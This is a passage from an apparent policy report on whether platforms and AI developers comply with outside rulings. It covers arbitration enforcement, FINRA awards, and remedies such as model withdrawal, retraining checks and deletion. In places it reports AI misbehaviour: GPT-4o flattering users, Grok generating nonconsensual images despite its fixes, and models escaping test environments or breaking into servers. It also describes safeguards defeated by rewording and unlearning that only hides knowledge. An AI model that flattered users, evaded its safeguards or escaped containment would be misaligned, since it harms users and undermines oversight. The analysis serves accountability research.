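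The Commission could put more pressure on platforms. The Act requires them to report what share of decisions they implement, and lists implementing decisions as one way to reduce the risks they create for society. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, including the duty of good faith. MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026) reports that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, wrote in February that it was closely monitoring how the rules on dispute bodies were working. But good faith is hard to define, since a platform can consider a ruling carefully and still reject it.

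### Why Meta obeys the Board

As far as outsiders can tell, Meta has carried out every order the Board has made about a post. Ease alone doesn't explain this compliance, as Downs and colleagues' argument about easy treaties might suggest. Restoring or deleting one post takes Meta almost no effort, but most of the European disputes also concern a single post or account, and Meta seldom does what User Rights recommends.

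The two bodies differ in other ways. The Board issues a few dozen decisions a year, most of them about posts that Meta has helped it examine, and journalists would notice if Meta refused to comply. User Rights accepted nearly 4,500 cases in 2025 and decided many of them without seeing the content. Following its rulings requires staff and systems, and Meta may reasonably distrust rulings made without seeing the post. But platforms could solve much of that problem by sending the content, and TikTok's record shows that a large company can follow most non-binding rulings if it chooses to. Meta's promise to obey the Board therefore probably makes a difference, although publicity and the small number of cases also help.

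That promise covers very little of what Meta does. On Facebook alone, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Users complained about 2.3 million removals, and Meta restored about 786,000 items after complaints. Meta's own appeals system corrects far more mistakes than any outside body could. An outsider can do more by finding the faulty rule or software behind a group of mistakes, but the Board can only advise Meta on its rules and software.

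Making all the Board's recommendations binding would carry risks. The Board sees a tiny, carefully chosen sample of disputes, and a rule that suits one of them might work badly for billions of other posts. Meta would also have more reason to narrow the Board's remit or stop funding it. A more limited change would require Meta to apply each ruling to identical posts and to meet the Board's tests before calling a recommendation complete. Meta could still reject advice, but it could not do something easier and call the recommendation complete.

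An order about one case can have wider effects when it applies to an AI developer. Meta can delete Hun Sen's video without changing how it treats any other politician, but a fault in an AI model can affect everyone who uses it. Correcting that fault for one complainant might therefore help many others. Fixing a model would also cost more than restoring a post, so Meta's compliance in small cases is weak evidence that an AI developer would comply.

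## Do losing parties obey binding awards? The record of arbitration

Companies and governments regularly lose millions in arbitration, so it shows what losing parties do when a ruling costs far more to obey than the Oversight Board's orders. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let one or more private individuals decide it instead of a court. The arbitrators' final decision, called an award, is binding, but they cannot enforce it themselves. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court for help.

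### From agreement to seizure

An award depends on an agreement to arbitrate, which companies usually write into a contract long before a dispute arises. The agreement normally names a seat, the place whose courts supervise the arbitration and can annul the award. If one side later refuses to take part, the arbitrators can proceed without it. If it sues in court instead, the other side can ask the judge to send the case to arbitration.

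Many losers pay once they have the award, or negotiate a discount. If the loser does neither, the winner can go to court in any country where the loser has property. More than 170 countries have joined the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), usually called the New York Convention, and their courts must recognise awards made abroad unless one of a few exceptions applies. The loser can object that the agreement was invalid, that it had no proper notice or chance to present its case, that the arbitrators decided something outside the agreement, that the parties had agreed on a different tribunal or procedure, or that the award is not yet binding or a court in the country where it was made has annulled it. The court can also refuse if its own law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate public policy. It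 cannot normally refuse because the arbitrators made a mistake about the facts or the law.

Once a court recognizes the award, the winner has the same tools as anyone else with a court judgment. It can demand information about the loser's assets, freeze bank accounts, seize and sell property, or intercept money that others owe the loser. It may have to repeat the process in each country where it finds assets worth seizing.

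Foreign investors with claims against governments can often use a separate route under the ICSID Convention of 1965, which created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank Group. National courts cannot annul an ICSID award. The loser can only ask a second ICSID panel to do so, on narrow grounds. Member countries must enforce the financial part of an award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts. In theory, a court only checks that the award is authentic, according to the legal directory Global Law Experts (2026). But the Convention leaves in place national laws that protect foreign governments' property from seizure, so an investor with a valid award can still be unable to collect the money.

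### How often losers pay

PwC and Queen Mary University of London's *International Arbitration* (2008) surveyed corporations about their experience of enforcing awards and settling disputes. Mondaq's summary of the results, *International Arbitration The Preferred Method Of Cross-Border Dispute Resolution, Says Survey* (2008), reports that losing parties complied voluntarily with almost 90% of awards, and that most companies that had to enforce an award did so within a year and recovered more than 75% of its value. According to the Law Gazette's *SURVEY*, only 19% of the companies had difficulty enforcing foreign awards.

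These figures depend on what companies remembered and chose to report, and nobody checked them against a list of awards. Companies that arbitrate across borders also tend to deal with established businesses that can pay. PwC, which sponsored the research, sells services to companies in disputes.

The latest survey in the series, White & Case and Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), is less precise but also found that losers generally comply voluntarily, private parties more so than states. Compliance was highest with consent awards, in which the arbitrators record a settlement the parties reached themselves. Just 8% of respondents said that parties "never" or "rarely" comply with those. The survey collected impressions, many from lawyers and arbitrators who make their living from arbitration.

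No one has a complete count of how often courts refuse to enforce awards. Albert Jan van den Berg, an arbitration scholar who edited a yearbook of court decisions on the New York Convention, estimated in the 2000s that courts had refused in about a tenth of the reported cases. The true share could be lower, because routine approvals are seldom published. It could be higher, because some countries publish few decisions and creditors who expect a hostile court may never apply for enforcement.

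Researchers have tracked governments more closely, but they mostly count unpaid awards. Nikos Lavranos, a specialist in investment law, ranks states each year by the number and value of the awards they have not paid. Venezuela came first in 2023, followed by Spain, Russia, Ukraine and Argentina, according to Wolters Kluwer's *States Comply Less With Investment Treaty Arbitration Awards*. A year later Spain ranked first. Its unpaid awards had risen from 15 to 24, and the sum it owed from at least $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Spain tops the ranking as the most non compliant state* (2025).

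A separate report by the consultancy Thorndon, described in City AM's *Governments owe $80bn in investor-state Arbitration losses*, found that the number of unpaid awards against governments more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. Their known value rose by only 31%, to over $83 billion, so the added awards must have been much smaller on average than the earlier ones, or had no published value.

Neither study gives a compliance rate. A state that attracts dozens of claims can rank badly even if it pays most of what it is ordered to pay, and some of the awards were still being challenged. Governments may also settle in private. The studies do show that a binding award against a state can go unpaid for years, and Spain is the clearest case because it can easily afford to pay.

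### Spain's renewable-energy awards

In 2007 Spain promised solar and wind producers generous prices for their electricity. It later cut the payments, and repealed the scheme in 2013 and 2014, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Foreign investors who had already built their plants brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026) counts 52 such claims, of which Spain has lost 27.

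By October 2026, Spain had yet to pay 27 awards worth €1.75 billion, according to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026). Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) estimates the total at more than €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of what Spanish public authorities spend in a year.

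Spain argues that European Union law forbids it to pay the awards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 and 2021 that investors from one EU country cannot use this kind of treaty arbitration against another, because it takes questions of EU law away from EU courts. The European Commission also treats compensation for the lost subsidies as state aid, which needs its approval. In 2018, ICSID arbitrators in the Antin case awarded two investors in Spanish solar projects €101 million plus interest. The Commission refused to let Spain pay because it considered the payment illegal aid (Balseiro, 2026, *Estados Unidos abre la puerta a incautar 135 millones de euros*).

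Spain therefore has to break either EU law or its promise under the ICSID Convention. The conflict is real, but it also suits Spain, which had argued against the arbitrators' jurisdiction on the same grounds. The conflict does not explain every delay, however. The bar on claims by EU investors did not apply to JGC, a Japanese company that won €23.5 million plus interest in 2021. Spain paid only in June 2025, when the creditor received €32 million that had been on deposit in Belgium since a seizure the year before, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025).

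The investors have had most success outside the EU. Federal judges in Washington at first disagreed about whether Spain was immune from the investors' claims. One held that EU law had prevented Spain from ever forming an arbitration agreement with EU investors. In August 2024 an appeals court ruled for the investors. It treated the objection as a dispute about how far Spain's consent extended, not whether an agreement existed, according to the law firm AGG's *Sovereign immunity in flux*. Spain asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The US government advised the Court in May 2026 not to take it but left open later challenges based on immunity, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Solicitor General Opposes Cert in Spain v. Blasket*. The Court rejected Spain's request on 29 June.

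Judgments have followed quickly. In August a federal judge allowed the Antin creditors to start seizing Spanish assets and refused to block their subpoenas for information about what Spain owns, according to Mealey's *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says* (2026). Balseiro reports that Spain said even posting a guarantee would break EU law, but did not show that it had recently asked the Commission for permission. The judge took Spain's insistence that it could not pay as a sign that it might never do so. By then, interest had raised the debt from €101 million to €135.7 million.

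Four more judgments against Spain brought the US total to 13 by early October, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto* (2026) puts the enforceable debt at about €935 million. Spain is still resisting enforcement, now with arguments that the Trump administration raised, Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports.

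Courts elsewhere have mostly agreed with American courts. An Australian court ordered Spain to pay over €469 million on four awards. Britain's Supreme Court ruled early in 2026 that Spain could not use immunity to stop registration of an ICSID award, and in October a Singapore court rejected Spain's appeal over a €291 million award to NextEra, an American energy company. But many investors have sold their awards to specialist funds such as Blasket Renewable Investments, and England's High Court held in November 2025 that an ICSID award cannot be sold this way (Cleary Gottlieb, *English High Court rules that awards rendered under the ICSID Convention*).

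Creditors still have to find property they can seize. Most countries let them seize property that a foreign government uses for business, but protect embassies, warships and other property with a public function. Blasket obtained a freeze on €75 million in air-traffic fees that Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation in Brussels, owed to Spain's state-owned operator, Enaire. A Belgian court lifted the freeze in October 2026, according to *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago* (Ponce de León, 2026). *Guerra judicial por las renovables* (Economía Digital, 2026) reports that creditors could not seize the Spanish football federation's money either, because an American court found that the federation controlled its own budget.

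By August 2026 the creditors had listed 400 Spanish assets that they thought they could seize (Morcillo 2026, *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar*). The American judgments make the creditors more likely to collect eventually. But the Antin investors won eight years ago, and a smaller creditor might have given up or gone bankrupt by now.

### Unpaid customers of American brokers

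Spain has money that its creditors struggle to reach. In American securities arbitration, customers who win face few legal obstacles to collecting, but the losing side often has no money. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under government supervision, runs the forum where most customers bring claims against their brokers. According to FINRA figures updated in December 2025, about a quarter of the customers who won damages over the previous five years had not been paid in full.

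| Year of award | Awards of damages | Unpaid awards | Share of awards | Amount awarded | Amount unpaid | Share of amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 62 | 24 | 39% | $21 million | $5 million | 24% |
| 2021 | 103 | 23 | 22% | $75 million | $19 million | 25% |
| 2022 | 111 | 30 | 27% | $111 million | $23 million | 21% |
| 2023 | 67 | 14 | 21% | $54 million | $11 million | 20% |
| 2024 | 61 | 15 | 25% | $59 million | $22 million | 37% |

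The unpaid share of the money awarded jumped in 2024, largely because of one $13.5 million award. Unpaid awards made up only about 1% of the customer cases FINRA closed that year, since 70% of cases settled and most of the rest ended without damages. Firms that can pay often settle, so those that keep contesting a claim or never appear are less likely to pay. In eight of the 15 unpaid cases from 2024, nobody contested the customer's claim.

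FINRA can suspend firms and brokers that do not pay arbitration awards, which is a strong sanction against those that want to stay in business. The losing party has 30 days to pay. If it does not, FINRA warns that it has 21 more days before it is suspended from the industry. A suspended firm or broker cannot return without paying or otherwise clearing the debt, for example through bankruptcy. FINRA began 17 of these suspension proceedings in 2024. But the threat has no effect on a firm that has closed or a broker who has changed careers, and FINRA says that most unpaid awards are against people and firms no longer active in the industry.

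That explanation is partly circular, since some of them are inactive only because FINRA suspended them for not paying. Their status when the customer filed the claim is better evidence. In 56 of the 91 unpaid cases from 2020 to 2023, an individual broker was already inactive by then. The pattern was weaker in 2024, when brokers and firms that were inactive at filing accounted for at most seven of the 15 cases and less than a tenth of the unpaid money. A firm can appear healthy when the customer files a claim and collapse before the award arrives. The firms involved are usually small, with a median of 14 registered brokers in 2024.

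The figures probably understate the problem a little. FINRA counts an award as paid if the parties agree on instalments or a later settlement, unless someone reports a missed payment. However, some customers with an unpaid award had already received a settlement from another broker or firm in the same case.

A common fund could pay these customers. *$100M Finra Fee Rebate Should Cover Unpaid Arb Awards* (Padalka, 2026) reports that the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors, criticised FINRA in March 2026 for giving $100 million back to its member firms when about $80 million in awards from 2020 to 2024 remained unpaid. One objection to a fund is that honest firms would pay for dishonest ones, and a firm close to collapse would have even less reason to be careful. But FINRA's members also benefit from public confidence in brokers, and FINRA usually has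 a better chance than the customer of spotting a firm that is running out of money.

### Collecting money and ordering action

Both groups of unpaid creditors at least had awards of money, which are the easiest kind to enforce. A court can collect a debt without the loser's cooperation by ordering a bank to hand over the balance of the loser's account. The money can come from any of the loser's accounts, and everyone can see when the debt has been paid.

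An award that orders the loser to do something depends on the loser's cooperation. Suppose arbitrators told a developer to stop its chatbot from revealing a woman's home address. The New York Convention covers more than monetary awards, so a court could recognise this one. But if the chatbot still gave out the address once in ten thousand attempts, the judge would have to decide whether the developer had complied, probably after hearing rival experts. If it had not, the judge could fine it or hold it in contempt. Daily fines can be very effective if they grow large enough, but a company may prefer to pay smaller ones and leave the address available.

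Under the ICSID Convention, other countries' courts have to enforce only the financial obligations in an award. If the arbitrators had ordered Spain to restore its old electricity prices, the Convention would not have required a judge in Washington or Sydney to enforce that order.

Orders to refrain from something are easier to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a company has released a model to the public despite an order to wait. Speed is the larger difficulty. The parties can take months to appoint a full tribunal, so some arbitration institutions offer an emergency arbitrator. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, the emergency arbitrator should normally rule within 15 days of receiving the file. National courts disagree about whether an emergency arbitrator's temporary order counts as an award under the New York Convention. A party that needs an interim hold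 and has a contract or statute to rely on may do better to ask a judge directly.

### People outside the contract

Arbitrators get their authority from the parties' consent, so people who never agreed to arbitrate usually can't bring a claim or be forced to answer one. The owner of a server that a model broke into, for example, would probably have to sue in court. Two developers could also settle a dispute about a dangerous model without consulting the people it endangered. Arbitration is often confidential, so those people might never learn of the settlement.

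English law, however, lets the parties to a contract give enforceable rights to a named outsider or group of outsiders, including a right to arbitrate. Investment treaties go further. In the Energy Charter Treaty, Spain had made a standing offer to arbitrate with any qualifying investor, so the solar investors could accept by filing a claim and did not need an arbitration clause in a contract with the government. ICANN's bylaws work in much the same way for people harmed by its decisions. Under the Bangladesh Accord, only the unions and brands could start a case, so the garment workers depended on the unions.

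A company's customers may have to arbitrate when they would rather go to court. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers required individual arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper for someone with a substantial claim. But a user who has lost $50 because of a faulty chatbot is unlikely to start a case alone, and an award to one user does not require the company to compensate others with the same complaint.

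### AI developers as debtors

Big American AI developers would be much easier to collect from than Spain. They have offices, bank accounts and expensive computing equipment in countries with effective courts, their customers owe them money every month, and they have no sovereign immunity. The winner of an award could also collect from a developer that has no property in the country where the harm occurred. European regulators have struggled to collect their fines from Clearview AI, and American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. But a European business with an arbitration award against Clearview could ask an American court to enforce it under the New York Convention.

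Most such developers could also pay an ordinary claim, but perhaps not a catastrophic one. A developer just large enough to be covered by California's SB 53 might be unable to pay for a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage. An award normally binds only the company that signed the agreement. If a developer signed through a subsidiary with little money, the winner could be left with an unpaid award, like the customer of a closed brokerage.

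A developer would probably pay an award to a cloud provider or a large corporate customer, because it needs their business and others in the industry would hear of a default. A single user has no such influence, and neither does a stranger whose server a model has damaged. In the securities industry, a third party, FINRA, supplies that pressure by excluding firms that leave awards unpaid. No organisation can currently do that to AI developers, although governments and large companies could refuse to buy from a developer with an unpaid award against it.

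Finally, a creditor needs a court with no stake in the result. American judges have no financial stake in a dispute between OpenAI and one of its customers, and they have ruled against Spain even though the EU's institutions supported Spain. National interest could matter more if foreign arbitrators ordered an American developer to hold back a model that the US government wanted to use. The developer could then argue that enforcing the order would violate American public policy. Judges usually interpret the public policy exception narrowly, but most of the awards for which they have considered it were about money.

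## Can a remedy against an AI developer be specified, delivered and checked?

A court can collect money from an unwilling developer, but it usually cannot repair or withdraw the developer's model. A review body that wants action therefore has to specify what the developer must do and then check whether the developer has done it. Both steps are much easier for some remedies than for others. The times in the table are rough estimates for a developer that cooperates.

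| Remedy | Who can carry it out | How an outsider can confirm it | Time needed | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an account | The developer | The user logs in | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Correct an output or record | The developer | Ask the question many times, in different words | Hours for a filter, months for a new model | Yes |
| Pay compensation | The developer or its insurer | Payment records | Days, once someone has set the sum | Only if the recipient can repay |
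| Delay or limit a release | The developer | Try to get access | Immediate | Yes, but the lost time is gone |
| Withdraw a model | The developer, if only it holds the weights | Try to use the model | Hours to days | Yes |
| Fix security | The developer and its suppliers | Repeat the attack | Hours to months | Yes |
| Retrain a model | The developer | Inspect the weights and training records | Weeks to months | Yes, if the old version survives |
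| Delete a model or data | Everyone who holds a copy | Search the company's storage, or trust its word | Days to months | No |
| Warn those affected | The developer or a regulator | Ask the recipients | Days, if the developer knows who they are | No |
| Install a monitor | A regulator, court or review body, with access from the developer | Read the monitor's reports | Weeks | Yes |

Users can check most of their own remedies, but it is harder for them to check that a chatbot has stopped making a false statement, because the same question can produce different answers. An order could require the developer to pass a test, such as having the chatbot answer 1,000 varied questions without repeating the falsehood. Passing would give 95% confidence that the chatbot repeats it in less than about 0.3% of answers to questions of that kind. Over a million such questions, that could still mean up to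 about 3,000 repeats, so the order has to specify an acceptable rate.

In June 2026 the FTC ordered an education technology company to strengthen its security and delete data it did not need, after a breach exposed the personal information of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). A reviewer could similarly order an AI developer to isolate its test environments, then have experts try to break out of them. If the experts failed, that would show that the developer had closed the known route, but other routes could still be open.

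### Withdrawing a model

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI says that it changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, began restoring the previous version the next day, and finished about 24 hours later.

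No reviewer ordered the withdrawal and OpenAI wanted to make it, so the episode shows what is technically possible, not what a reluctant company would do. It also shows how a company can discount a warning. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its automated tests and to favourable reactions from users in a trial.

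Withdrawal is also easy to reverse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. An order to withdraw a model therefore harms people who rely on it, but the harm need not be permanent.

None of this works after a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded and shared them.

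A developer that had to recall an open model could close its download page and ask hosting companies to do the same. It could not delete the copies on private computers, and nobody has a list of those. Owners of a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. The EU AI Act lets the Commission request the recall of a model, but for an open model, only a decision made before release can be fully effective.

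### Retraining and deletion

Retraining is harder to check than withdrawal because outsiders see only a model's answers. Suppose a reviewer told a developer to retrain a model so that it could no longer help with a certain kind of cyberattack. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocked such requests. Either version would refuse the reviewer's test questions, but the filtered model would still have the ability, and anyone who got round the filter or stole the weights could use it.

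Even genuine retraining may hide knowledge without removing it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested methods for making language models forget facts. When they retrained the altered models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on others. A reviewer with access to the weights could check for this by slightly retraining a copy and testing whether the dangerous ability returns.

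Training records offer another check. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that a developer give an inspector its training data, code and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. The inspector would rerun parts of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. Developers would be reluctant to let a stranger see all this, but an evaluator who already worked inside the company might be able to run the check.

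Deletion has a longer legal record. The FTC first ordered it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken Facebook users' data. The order had little practical effect because the company had already gone bankrupt. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a review of the remedy by the law firm Mintz, quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, as arguing that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from "any algorithm developed using it".

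The FTC's case against the photo app Everalbum is a better test. In January 2021 the company agreed to delete, within 90 days, any models it had built with improperly obtained user data. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported to the FTC that it had done so. The FTC later used the same remedy against the owner of Weight Watchers, the school platform Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

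In the Everalbum case, the public evidence of deletion is the company's own report. A signed report has some value, because lying to the FTC could bring heavy penalties. But a copy of a model can fit on a few disks, and an inspector who searched every server the company disclosed could still miss a hidden copy.

The FTC has since become less keen on deletion orders. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called them "among the more extreme measures", although he did not rule them out (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The settlement required no payment and no deletion. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains that the FTC could not fine a company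 for a first offence of this type.

Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, certifying this to the FTC on 7 April, and on 16 April it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The case gives some support to the view that publicity and political attention can produce a remedy without an order. But the deletion came 12 years after the transfer and about seven years after the New York Times reported it. By then Clarifai had had plenty of time to benefit from the photos, and a company gives up little by deleting old facial recognition models.

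The FTC could in principle make a company delete a large language model that it had trained on improperly obtained data, as CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* points out. A frontier model may have cost a great deal to train and have hundreds of millions of users, so deleting it because of a small part of its training data would be disproportionate to most privacy violations. Slaughter herself based the remedy on the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. Deletion makes more sense for a model built mainly from stolen data, or one so dangerous that nobody should keep a copy.

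### Grok's sexualised images

The best recent test of several remedies together involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. On 29 December 2025 xAI launched an image-editing feature, and users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok generated at 23,000 or more.

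Outsiders could measure the problem without xAI's help because Grok posted its pictures publicly. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and found that 53% of the images of people showed them in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly (2026). The group could not have examined images that users made in private chats this way.

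X made its first changes within days. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted the company on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X replied by the deadline. LexisNexis (2026) reports that on 9 January Grok was showing users a message that only paying subscribers could edit images, and that the number of explicit pictures fell noticeably. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California announced another on 14 January. Later that day X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, and would block such images in places where they were illegal (PBS, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

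X restricted the feature 11 days after its launch and announced a fuller fix after 16 days. Nobody had yet made a formal finding against the company, but it was facing bad publicity, two national bans and several investigations at once, so nobody can say which of them mattered most.

The fix was incomplete. Reuters found that Grok would still produce sexualised images even when told that the people in them had not consented (The News International, 2026, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*). The Dutch organisation Offlimits, which fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). xAI told the judge that it had tightened its safeguards in January and could not prevent all abuse. But Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of a naked person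 shortly before the hearing, and the court rejected xAI's claim to have solved the problem (Al Jazeera, *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*).

On 26 March, 87 days after the feature's launch, the Amsterdam court banned the use of Grok to generate images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X could not offer Grok on its platform while the violations continued. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the companies also had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied. The penalty was €100,000 a day for each of three companies, up to €10 million each, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026).

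This order is good in that it names the prohibited result and leaves the engineering to xAI, and Offlimits can check compliance by trying to make the images again. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. But the penalty would reach its limit after 100 days, and the ban does not settle how Grok could know whether someone had consented, so a company that wanted to be safe would have to refuse all such requests.

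Regulators have been much slower to decide. In mid-October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding, although it had persuaded X to correct a separate fault that let unverified users see pornography (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can order a company to remedy harm, and in the most serious cases of continuing violations it can ask a court for an interim order blocking a service. In January it said its investigations had to be "legally robust and fairly decided". The European Commission was still investigating Grok in early December.

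X now sends Ofcom quarterly performance reports, and the first showed that the company had met agreed targets for reviewing complaints about illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly. Such reports are an easy form of monitoring, but the company may leave out what matters. Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual risk assessments under EU law without assessing Grok at all. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. An independent monitor would need the right to decide which products to examine.

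### A finding ten days before launch

Ofcom could investigate Grok for months because the feature was already public and X had restricted it. A reviewer who finds a danger just before a launch has much less time. Suppose a reviewer discovers ten days before launch that a new model can take over the control systems of electricity grids, and that simply rewording a request defeats its safeguards. The developer plans to keep the weights on its own servers.

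No developer has a charter that gives an independent outside body full power over releases, so the deadlines in the charter column are illustrative.

| Days to launch | White House Accord | Charter with binding power | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The auditor tells the company and a committee of its board | The reviewer notifies the developer, which must freeze the launch | The reviewer tells the developer and may alert the Commission |
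| 9 | The committee must see that the company fixes the problem, with no deadline | The developer must hand over its test records | The developer must assess and reduce the risk, with no fixed date |
| 7 | No required step | A duty panel must confirm or lift the hold | The Commission may demand information and set a deadline for it |
| 6 to 2 | No required step | The developer may appeal, and separate experts must repeat the test | The Commission may evaluate the model, with no deadline |
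| 1 | Management or the board decides whether to launch | The appeal panel must allow the launch, limit it or extend the hold | The Commission may request restrictions, with no deadline |
| 0 | The launch goes ahead unless the company has stopped it | The developer must follow the panel's decision | The launch goes ahead unless the developer or Commission has stopped it |

The Accord does not require an audit before each launch, so the reviewer might not be testing the model at this point. The company could also argue that its controls were working as intended and that its engineers had not foreseen this attack. A conscientious board committee could still stop the release, but it could also accept a promise to repair the safeguards afterwards. Mascellino reports that the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could use those meetings to agree on deadlines.

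Federal officials might already have the model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the voluntary early access in the June executive order starts 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and also covers certain operators of critical infrastructure. Grid operators with that access would have had 20 days to look for weaknesses by the time the reviewer found the danger. They could use the last ten days to repair some of them, which would reduce the harm from a launch even if nobody could stop it.

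Under the charter, the developer would have to wait, but only briefly if the reviewer was wrong. The appeal panel would need to decide only whether the attack worked when other experts repeated it and whether the developer's proposed fix stopped it, not whether the model was safe in every respect. If the panel cleared the model the day before launch, the developer would lose no time. If the attack still worked, the panel could let a few vetted customers use the model while the developer repaired the safeguards.

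European law gives the Commission stronger powers than anyone has under the Accord, but it sets no timetable that fits the ten days. It is also unclear how quickly the Commission could use those powers against a model not yet on the market. Before launch, most of the pressure on a developer would come from its own duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a safety report by the time of release. So the developer judges the risks first, and the Commission may have to correct that judgment after the model is in use.

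### Wrong rulings and interim holds

A reviewer can wrongly stop a safe model or wrongly clear a dangerous one. A wrongful hold would cost the developer revenue and could keep the model from customers who would have used it to find and repair weaknesses in the grid. A wrongful clearance can cause irreversible harm. For example, X restricted Grok in 16 days but could not delete every copy of the pictures or make people forget them.

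A reviewer can estimate roughly how likely harm must be to justify holding a release. Suppose delay costs $20 million a day, and a dangerous release would cause $10 billion in damage that a ten-day hold would prevent. The hold costs $200 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 2%. More generally, a hold is worthwhile when the probability of harm multiplied by the damage the hold would prevent exceeds the daily cost multiplied by the number of days.

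If a reviewer ordered a hold whenever the chance of harm was just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 holds would turn out to be unnecessary. Developers would cite them as evidence of the reviewer's incompetence, even though the policy was sensible. But this reasoning could justify almost any delay if a reviewer imagined a large enough disaster, and nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely. A hold also does less good if a competitor already sells a model with the same ability, or if ten days is too short to fix anything and the hold only postpones the harm.

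Public authorities can reverse their own remedies. In 2024 the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool, over the tool's ability to write fake customer reviews. It set the order aside the following year because it thought the original complaint had failed to show a violation and the order burdened AI innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025). The reversal followed a change of administration, so it does not prove that the first decision was wrong. A year is far too long for a developer with a model ready to launch to wait for a correction.

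Because reviewers can make both kinds of error, an interim hold should be easy to start and quick to end. A reviewer should need only credible evidence of serious harm to freeze a launch for a few days, but much stronger evidence to extend the hold. The hold should expire unless the appeal panel renews it with written reasons. The panel should exclude the reviewer who ordered the hold, because that person may be reluctant to admit a mistake and will expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

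Courts often require a party seeking an interim injunction to promise to compensate the other side if the injunction proves unjustified. A review body could not afford to compensate the developer of a frontier model, so the developer's main protection would have to be the deadline. Developers could protect themselves further by submitting models at least a month before launch, which would leave time for a finding, an appeal and perhaps a repair without delaying the launch.

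The case for a hold is strongest when a developer plans to publish the weights, because publication cannot be reversed. For a model on the developer's own servers, the panel could more often allow a limited release with close monitoring, provided the developer kept the previous version ready to restore. To prevent escapes during testing like those of 2026, the reviewer would also need the power to pause tests.

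## What would make an AI developer obey a ruling it dislikes?

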